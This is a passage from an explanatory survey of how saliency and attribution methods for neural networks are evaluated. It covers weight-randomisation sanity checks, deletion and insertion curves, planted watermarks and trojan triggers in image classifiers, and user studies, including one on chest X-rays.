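where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within a patch of each map, σ_AB measures how far the two patches vary together, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a σ_AB of about 0, so the similarity is close to 0 as well, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in this test whether or not they are faithful.

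The order of randomisation also matters, because changing the weights in the upper layers cannot make the output respond to an input that the lower layers do not respond to. In the loan network, h2 is off for applicant 111, so the district's slope stays at 0 whatever the last layer's weights are, and a faithful map must still show that 0. Highly active regions also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and the stronger group's contribution is positive, random weights let the weaker group outweigh it only about 3% of the time. Networks with skip connections change even less because part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer, so a map that changed completely would be wrong for them.

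Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should change the explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much the map changes. They acknowledge that their own blurring test also has weaknesses, since the result depends on how the researcher alters the image.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (MPRT is short for model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps of 50 or so noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which removes some of the noise that flatters gradients. Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

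score = [ ξ(map after) − ξ(map before) ] / ξ(map before)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. It is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly over the histogram's bins. If 80% of pixels fall in one bin and 20% in another, the entropy is 0.50. If randomising the network spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 1.8.

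The repairs changed the ranking considerably. Gradient methods lost the most from smoothing, and guided backpropagation moved above them under Efficient MPRT, reversing the 2018 result. No method came first on every combination of network and dataset. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so all the methods passed the test if it is treated as pass/fail, but none of the maps became as disordered as the network's own output.

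The new tests are not reliable enough to settle the ranking either. Hedström and colleagues included maps of pure random numbers, which should always come last. These maps usually scored lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them. The researchers also rated how well each test tolerates slight disturbances and reacts to severe ones, with 1 as a perfect rating. Across 16 settings, the original test got between 0.52 and 0.69 and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. Efficient MPRT also uses a histogram, which ignores position, so it would register no change if randomising the weights moved every highlight to another part of the image without changing the values.

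If the signed map stays the same after the whole network has been randomised, it fails the test and is no evidence of what the network learned about that image. Passing shows at most that the map depends on the weights in some way. Researchers still infer more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random noise would also have passed the test.

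### Explanations of networks that know nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false discoveries, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis.

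The proposed test compares a finding with what the same method reports for random versions of the network. The auditor chooses a number T that measures the finding, computes it for the real network, then computes it for B networks with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

Suppose an auditor suspects that a network for reading X-rays relies on a watermark, because 30% of the saliency falls on it. The auditor randomises the network 20 times, and six of the random versions also put at least 30% there, perhaps because the watermark has sharp edges. Counting the trained network, 7 of the 21 versions reach 30%, so p is 0.33 and the map gives little reason to think that training contributed to the saliency on the watermark. If none of the random versions had reached 30%, p would be 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

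The paper relies on Adebayo and colleagues for saliency maps, and its own experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's hidden values. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews using any layer of BERT, a language model, and did much better than guessing. But when compared with results from 100 randomised copies of BERT, their performance was not statistically significant for any layer. For parts of speech, probes did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already present in the words' embeddings and remained after passing through random layers.

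The test statistic T needs to be chosen carefully when the auditor moves from probes to saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between a map's scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs, but an accurate method is accurate for random networks too. For example, the gradient of a linear network is exactly right whatever its weights are, so it would score perfectly on the real network and on every random copy, and p would be 1. A statistic about the content of the finding, like the share of saliency on the watermark, avoids this problem. Even then, a low p would show only that training made the watermark stand out in the map, not that the watermark affects the diagnosis.

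The paper also recommends milder comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the network, each of which rules out a different alternative. It argues that significance tests are not enough, mainly because several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Adding more random copies would not resolve this, so it says researchers should report all the explanations that fit.

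### Removing the highest-scoring inputs

Removal tests change the input without changing the network. To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes input features in order, from most to least salient, and records the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall early. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the most salient features first, so a good ranking should make the output rise early. Researchers summarise each curve by its average height, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

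For applicant 111, removing an input can mean setting it to 0. Integrated Gradients from baseline 000 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so income and "no debt" tie for first place. Shapley values give (0, 0.5, 0.5), so "no debt" and the district tie for first place. The table shows the loan score after each step for both ways of breaking each tie.

| Method | Order | Deletion | Average | Insertion | Average |
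|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | income, no debt, district | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.17 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | no debt, income, district | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.17 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | no debt, district, income | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | district, no debt, income | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.17 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

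The third row does best on deletion and the fourth does best on insertion, although both come from the same Shapley values. In the second row, the score falls, recovers and falls again, because removing income from an applicant in district A switches on h2. Shapley values do better overall, but that doesn't mean the Integrated Gradients scores are wrong. The curves favour Shapley values because both are calculated by switching inputs one at a time.

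Some researchers use a pair of deletion curves instead. One curve removes the most important features first and the other the least important first, and the gap between them measures the map's quality. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, average the gap over K steps and divide by the largest possible drop:

gap = (1/K) Σ_k [ accuracy with the k least important removed − accuracy with the k most important removed ] / [ accuracy on intact inputs − accuracy with everything removed ]

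Suppose a network's accuracy is 90% on intact images and 10% on fully blanked ones. Removing the most important pixels first lowers it to 60%, 40% and 20% in three steps, while removing the least important first lowers it to 88%, 80% and 66%. The differences average 38 points out of a possible 80, so the gap is about 0.48. A random ranking should give a gap of about 0 on average, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

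### Inputs the network has never seen

Zero is a valid input in the loan network, so every step on those curves describes a possible applicant. But a photograph with a thousand black squares is unlike anything in most networks' training data. When the output drops, the auditor cannot tell whether the network has lost the information it relied on or is reacting badly to the squares. Zeros in a sound recording similarly create sudden silences. If a map marks every pixel of a dog, deleting them leaves a dog-shaped hole, which can still reveal the answer.

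A procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids testing a network on kinds of input it did not see in training. Researchers blank the highest-scoring features in the training and test data, train a new network on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. A fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

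Removing inputs and retraining measures what a new network can learn from the remaining data, but an auditor has to explain decisions by the network in use. Suppose a lender's records contain postcode and district, which carry the same information, and its network uses only the postcode. A correct map ranks the postcode first. After the postcode is removed, the retrained network uses the district instead, its accuracy doesn't fall, and the map scores poorly. The removal itself can also give away the answer. If a method happened to blank the left side of every cat picture and the right side of every dog picture, the new network could learn to classify perfectly from the position of the blank.

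Another approach, ROAD, fills each gap with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels and uses the original network without retraining it. The altered image looks more natural, but this may restore some of what the researcher meant to remove. If scattered single pixels are missing from a blue sky, for example, their colours can be estimated almost exactly from their neighbours.

Hsieh and colleagues trace doubts about these measures partly to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, a 2020 paper by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues. They cite it for evidence that the ranking of methods can depend on whether the most or least important features are removed first, and that results vary between datasets, models and measures. They also report that Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper showed in 2025 that insertion and deletion scores for image classifiers still suffer from unfamiliar inputs. *The Dead Salmons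 of AI Interpretability* cites another 2025 evaluation, by Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns, among the evidence that small changes to an input can radically change its explanation.

A steep deletion curve therefore shows that the top-ranked inputs, as a group, affect this network's output when they are replaced with the chosen values. It doesn't show that each of those inputs matters, or that lower-ranked ones don't. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the map may be wrong, the network may have redundant evidence, or the replacement may have left the information in place. Repeating the test with several replacements helps, because a drop that appears with black pixels, blurring and interpolation is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

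### Replacing inputs with adversarial values

Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), the method that Hsieh and colleagues propose, replaces features with values chosen to mislead the network. It first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input, meaning a copy with limited changes that push the network towards a wrong answer:

1. Add a little random noise to the input.
2. Calculate the slope of the network's error with respect to every feature.
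3. Move each feature a step in the direction that increases the error.
4. Pull the copy back if it has moved further than a set distance from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all.

Hsieh and colleagues set the distance between the original inputs and their adversarial copies so that the network's accuracy on the full copies is about as low as guessing. To "remove" a feature, they replace its value in the original with the value from the adversarial copy. This adds no black squares or silences to the input and leaves no neighbouring value from which the old information could be recovered.

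AIM was compared with zeros and interpolation on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Random maps generally gave a gap closer to 0 with AIM than with the other two. Another test checked whether saliency methods kept the same ranking when the least important features were removed first instead of the most important. The rankings were most consistent with AIM in 30 of 48 settings, with interpolation in 10 and with zeros in 8.

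The choice of replacement for removed inputs affected which explanation method scored best. Hsieh and colleagues identified the most faithful method for each of six kinds of features, such as image regions or sound waves. The best method under AIM was never the best under interpolation or zeros, while interpolation and zeros gave the same result for four of the six. For spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time, the best methods under interpolation and zeros were among the least faithful under AIM. An auditor who reads that a saliency method "scored best for faithfulness" needs to know what the researchers put in place of the missing inputs.

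AIM's higher consistency doesn't prove that its choice is the right one, as Hsieh and colleagues point out. Its design also favours maps that rank features by the size of their slopes, ignoring the sign, because when the changes are small, copying one adversarial value into the input increases the error by roughly the size of the change times the size of that feature's slope. In four of the five comparisons on sound and EEG data, AIM chose a map of this kind. Hsieh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such maps capture the network's sensitivity better. They do capture sensitivity to small changes better, but an auditor might want to know other things too. For applicant 111, the slope for district A is 0, so copying in a slightly altered district would change nothing, and a map that gave the district half the credit would score worse for it.

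## Tests with a cause planted in advance

Removal tests cannot show which saliency map is right, because nobody knows what the network relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut feature, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. They then know at least one feature the network uses and can check whether an explanation reveals it.

### The tag in the horse pictures

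The best-known success of this kind involved a shortcut that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. For some horse pictures, the neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. Nobody had previously noticed these tags, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

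The researchers then tested the tag directly by editing pictures. Cutting it out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector model much less confident that they showed horses, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the map to decide what to test, but it was these edits that showed the model relied on the tag.

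Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps by computer, since nobody can read thousands of them one by one. This exposed a second shortcut, in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the pictures at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they checked the maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the flaw was real. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes programs for this kind of analysis and repeats the horse example.

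These successes don't show how often a map highlights a tag that a model has not learned to use as a shortcut. To measure that, researchers need models for which they control what the tag means.

### One watermark in three roles

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs. They made three versions of the data with the same translucent logo:

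- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starting points per split. The table gives the average AUROC, which here is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

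| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well on all three kinds of test data.

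Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, GradientSHAP and Deconvolution. GradientSHAP averages slopes at random points between a baseline and the input. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive parts. For comparison, they also ran an edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all. They measured how strongly each map highlighted the watermark with the ratio

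RIW = average importance of a pixel in the watermark / average importance of a pixel in the whole image

A ratio of 2 means that watermark pixels scored twice as high as the average pixel. The next table gives the average ratios for cat pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
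| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The confounded networks had only slightly higher ratios than the balanced networks, and the highest ratios came from networks that had never seen the watermark in training. A high ratio is therefore not a reliable sign that a network learned the shortcut.

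Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratios, depending on the method. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. An auditor who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have almost no evidence about whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs.

The maps also missed the shortcut when it depended on the watermark being absent. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so for a confounded network an empty space there was evidence for "cat". But in cat pictures without the watermark, Integrated Gradients gave that area a ratio of only 1.11 for confounded networks, compared with 1.17 for networks trained without watermarks.

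A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter than normal. Networks trained on it fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the confounded networks, which is what an auditor would want.

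### Why a harmless watermark can score highly

One possible reason is that the watermark acts as a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model to cancel noise in another feature. Suppose a model must decide whether people weigh more than 80 kg. It knows what the scales show when they are dressed and how much their clothes weigh. If clothing has nothing to do with body weight, the clothes alone are useless for the decision. But the best model subtracts them:

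score = reading − clothes − 80

For someone with a reading of 83 kg and 4 kg of clothes, the score is −1, so the model correctly answers "no". The slope for clothes is −1, equal in size and opposite in sign to the slope for the reading. A saliency map that highlights the clothes is faithful, because the model uses them. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model treats heavy clothes as a sign of a heavy or light person.

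A watermark that covers part of a cat can work in the same way, since a network may need to account for the watermark in order to recognise the cat underneath. Clark and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This definition suits an auditor looking for shortcuts, but it is too strict for one asking whether a feature affected the output. The distinction can have legal consequences. They mention models that might use race or sex solely to remove the influence of these factors from predictions of reoffending. An auditor cannot tell this use from discrimination by an attribution score alone.

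However, suppression cannot explain the main pattern. The balanced networks, which had learned to deal with the watermark, gave it less importance than the networks that had never seen it, whereas suppression would have led them to give it more. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence was the main cause.

They supported this by reversing the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well as before, but GradientSHAP and the ε-rule now gave the area *less* importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. This follows largely from the formulas, since both methods in effect multiply slopes by pixel values, and the brightest pixels now have values near 0. With a baseline of zero, reversing the code also changes the baseline from a black picture to a white one, so the scores measure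 importance relative to a different picture.

The results do not fully support the claim that the maps are largely independent of the model. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures but only 0.87 or 0.85 when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks affected their output and a faithful map should give them some importance. When these networks are included, the training data explain between 8% and 31% of the variation in the ratios, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that prominence is not the only factor. The horse pictures are also a counterexample, because the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider even though the tag was in the picture.

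Using absolute scores may have hidden a real difference, as it did in some weight-randomisation tests. Signed scores might have separated the two networks better, because the watermark should count towards "dog" in a confounded network, whereas there is no reason for it to favour either class in a balanced one. The ratios still describe what people see on the many heat maps that omit signs.

Clark and colleagues also left every method at its default settings, and for the αβ-rule they used the same values as the horse study. Another baseline or propagation rule might have worked better, but choosing one by its results requires knowing the right answer, which an auditor normally doesn't know. A more serious limit is that each experiment used one small network design, so the percentages may not apply to others.

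### Triggers, edge detectors and blank maps

An earlier benchmark used networks with trojans, planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted small patches into about one in 3,000 training images and changed the labels. Adding a smiley emoji, for example, made the trained network classify 95.8% of pictures as bullfrogs. The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger and compared each map with the patch's true position.

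The first version of this test measured the average difference between each method's map and a correct map, which had 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except occlusion, which covers parts of an image, usually did worse than a blank map of zeros.

A useful map can do worse than a blank one. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of an image of 224 by 224, so the blank map's average error is only 0.08. If a map gives every patch pixel 0.5 and every other pixel 0.1, its average error is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.1, or about 0.13. That is higher than the blank map's error, although anyone looking at the map would spot the patch at once. The standard can also be too easy, because a map that marks only one pixel of the patch would beat the blank map without being much help.

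The later version of the benchmark dropped the blank map and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's position. Most methods had beaten an edge detector on the earlier measure, but most struggled to on this one, so the verdict depends heavily on the measure. Over 100 images, only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently, while five other methods did modestly better than it on average. Occlusion did well on both measures, which makes sense because covering the patch directly tests whether it affects the output. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is less suited to very small features, very large ones and features that work in combination.

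Casper and colleagues also point out that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find. An auditor would rarely have pictures containing a trigger that nobody knows about. The researchers therefore tested programs that build images from scratch to provoke a chosen output. People tried to use these images to pick the trigger from eight options. On average, no single program helped them choose correctly more than half of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

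### Suspected and unsuspected flaws

Auditors who suspect a particular shortcut can choose inputs that contain it. In the loan network, removing one input at a time from applicant 001 gives (0, 0, 1), which exposes the district. An auditor without that suspicion might start from applicant 111 and get (0, 1, 0), where the district scores 0.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted an easily visible shortcut by putting every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could then tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal. They compared the network's saliency maps with two versions of the right answer. The first marked the whole background equally, and most methods had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with it. The second weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the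 background alone, and the similarities rose to 0.78 to 0.98. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored 0.08 on the first comparison and 0.98 on the second. The high scores therefore partly reflect each method's consistency with itself.

The maps did highlight the background, but participants did not firmly reject the network. The 54 participants rated their willingness to recommend it on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients.

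The same lead researchers later tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog pictures. To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they added it to pictures from other classes and counted how often the network switched to the class tied to that feature. They classed networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on it, and those that switched less than 10% as normal.

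They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted feature. The table gives the average similarity for pictures with the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
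| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the maps pointed to the tag almost as strongly when the network didn't rely on it as when it did, and the gradient did so even more strongly. The 2026 watermark results show similar false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even in networks that used it.

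Adebayo and colleagues recommend confirming a visible shortcut by using inputs that contain it and calculating the map for the class it is tied to. Even then, a highlighted tag is not enough to show that the model relies on it, because of the false alarms. An auditor who can already name the feature can test it more directly, as the researchers did, by adding it to other pictures, which requires only querying the model.

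They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For networks that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without any explanation was 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, whether or not people had been warned, so the maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user has defined. TCAV can test for a tag only if someone thinks to define "tag" as a concept.

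An auditor could instead look for anything unusual in a network's maps, but would need to know how much the maps of normal networks differ. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 normal networks from different random starting points and compared them with 24 networks that had known flaws. Their score for one image is

anomaly score = average distance from the suspect map to the normal maps / average distance between normal maps

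If normal maps differ from each other by 0.2 on average and the suspect map differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. A method detects a flaw if the suspect network's average score over 50 ordinary images is higher than every normal network's.

Each method detected nearly all of the ten networks with stark flaws, but most of those networks also had noticeably lower accuracy, which an ordinary test would reveal. The table shows how many of the other 14 each method detected. A backdoor is a planted trigger like those in the trojan benchmark. The printed label is the correct class number, which the researchers added to some of the training images. Caricatures are synthetic images that exaggerate what one layer of the network responds to.

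| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Printed label (4) | Trained on blurred faces (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these counts depend on how the researchers measured distance. With another measure, guided backpropagation detected only one backdoor instead of four.

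Denain and Steinhardt then mixed images that contained the trigger with ordinary ones and checked whether the triggered images had higher anomaly scores. For backdoors, the four attribution methods now did almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1. Integrated Gradients had detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary images, but it picked out the triggered images for all six. The maps therefore gave strong evidence of a backdoor, but only to someone who already had images containing the trigger. Access to the trigger did not always help. For the network trained with the label printed on every image, Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 0.42, no better than guessing.

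Denain and Steinhardt meant these tests to be easy. The normal networks differed only in their random starting points, and half of the backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training images. Few auditors will have a dozen normal copies of a company's model for comparison, so a method's failure on these tests is more informative than its success.

The absence of a shortcut can also cause a mistake, as with the missing watermark on cats. In the loan network, removing inputs from applicant 000 gives scores of (0, 0, 0) because every input is already 0, although an address in district A would have led to approval. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) planted a shortcut by adding a red square to every training picture of a sheep but to none of a cow. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, a Grad-CAM map highlighted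 mainly the sheep, which did not show that the missing square was the cause.

Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training data instead. Their method works in three steps:

1. Calculate how the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error on the test picture.
2. Find the training pictures that would push the weights in the most similar direction.
3. Calculate which pixels of those training pictures affect the similarity most.

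The most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the pixel scores highlighted the square. When the researchers put the square on more of the training pictures, the network relied on it more and the method scored it as more important. The method is promising for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, because the auditor doesn't need a test picture that contains one. But it requires access to the training data and the network's weights. A bright red square in a fixed place is also easier to recognise than most real shortcuts.

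An extracted rule can describe an absence, for example "if there is no red square, answer cow", if its vocabulary includes the square. Rules can also raise false alarms, as those from DeepRED and REM-D did on the XOR puzzle. Suppose a network identifies dogs perfectly by their ears and ignores watermarks. On data like Clark and colleagues' confounded pictures, the rule "dog if there is a watermark, otherwise cat" would still agree with the network 80% of the time. On the balanced pictures, agreement would fall to 50%, which would show that the rule was wrong.

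## Studies of people and of systems in use

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation, so researchers test whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. In the loan network, someone who sees the Integrated Gradients scores for applicant 111, (0.5, 0.5, 0), might expect the network to refuse applicant 011, who has no debt but not enough income. The network approves that applicant because of the district. Someone with the complete rule could predict all eight decisions.

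### Feeling informed and being informed

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared people's opinions of saliency maps, how well people used the maps, and the maps' scores on seven mathematical metrics. They analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw only one kind of map, made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

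After a comprehension test and two practice rounds, participants completed 12 rounds, each about one class of picture, such as ostriches. In each round, they saw three pictures with their saliency maps, estimated how accurate the classifier was for that class, and then judged which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. The table gives the averages, including three of the metrics.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
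|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in the accuracy estimate (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of saliency inside a box around the object | 39% | 44% | 41% |

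None of the differences in satisfaction or trust was statistically significant, but Grad-CAM led to better accuracy estimates than the other two methods and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Part of its advantage may come from how the maps looked. The original picture was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind LIME's and absent behind those from guided backpropagation, although everyone also saw the original above the map.

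Participants overestimated how much they had learned, and the differences between methods were small by comparison. After the practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. They then got almost 40% of their predictions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The classifier, ResNet50, is right about three-quarters of the time on the dataset the pictures came from. If the experiment's pictures were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have made fewer mistakes than any of the three groups.

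Every participant saw maps, so this experiment can't show whether maps are better than no maps. A 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which included people without maps, found that maps helped participants notice some of the features a network responded to but helped them very little to predict its answers for new pictures. Kares and colleagues describe similarly mixed results elsewhere. Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of three classifiers in a 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues. Another 2022 experiment, by Khadivpour and colleagues, had only 20 participants, who preferred Grad-CAM to LIME but predicted the model's answers about equally well with either.

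Trust in a model is a poor measure of how well an explanation serves an auditor, because a good explanation of a flawed model should reduce that trust. Saliency maps reduced it only slightly in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

In a study by Kares and colleagues, mathematical metrics were not a reliable substitute for testing people. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, but people who used its maps did no better than those who used LIME's. The researchers suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Auditors have reason to be wary of this suggestion, because the method's maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised.

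Within each group, the researchers also checked whether better metric scores for the maps were associated with better accuracy estimates. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, and so was more saliency inside the box for guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. But for LIME, better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more after slight changes to the picture were associated with better estimates. These associations come from only 12 classes of picture, so a few unusual classes could have produced them.

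In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation for models that classify text or tables, including LIME and the if-then rules that Anchors produces. Participants predicted a model's answers for new cases, or for altered versions of cases they had already seen. LIME clearly helped with tables, and explanations based on similar examples helped with altered cases, but the rules had no clear benefit. This may be partly because a rule from Anchors covers only the cases that meet its conditions. A reader who knows that income and no debt is enough for approval still has to guess the model's decision for every other applicant. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

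### Chest X-rays and doctors' markings

Doctors can't easily run their own experiments on a diagnostic model, so a picture of what it relied on appeals to them. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that heat maps could help physicians see whether a model relies on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how closely saliency maps match radiologists' markings. They trained networks of three designs on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested seven saliency methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They applied three of the methods to all three designs and the other four to only one. Each result came from an ensemble of 30 networks. Two radiologists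 marked the findings on the test X-rays as the standard, and three others marked them separately to show how much experts differ.

The researchers converted each heat map into a marked area and measured its overlap with the standard:

overlap = area inside both markings / area inside at least one of them

For example, if the radiologists mark 100 small squares and the map marks 200, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60/240 = 0.25. A second measure, the hit rate, counts how often the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the radiologists' marking. The two measures can differ widely. On one X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, the overlap was only 0.078, but the highest-scoring pixel was inside the marking.

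Grad-CAM generally did best when used with a design called DenseNet121. Across the ten findings, its overlap was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain some of this, since a small lesion can fit inside a single cell.

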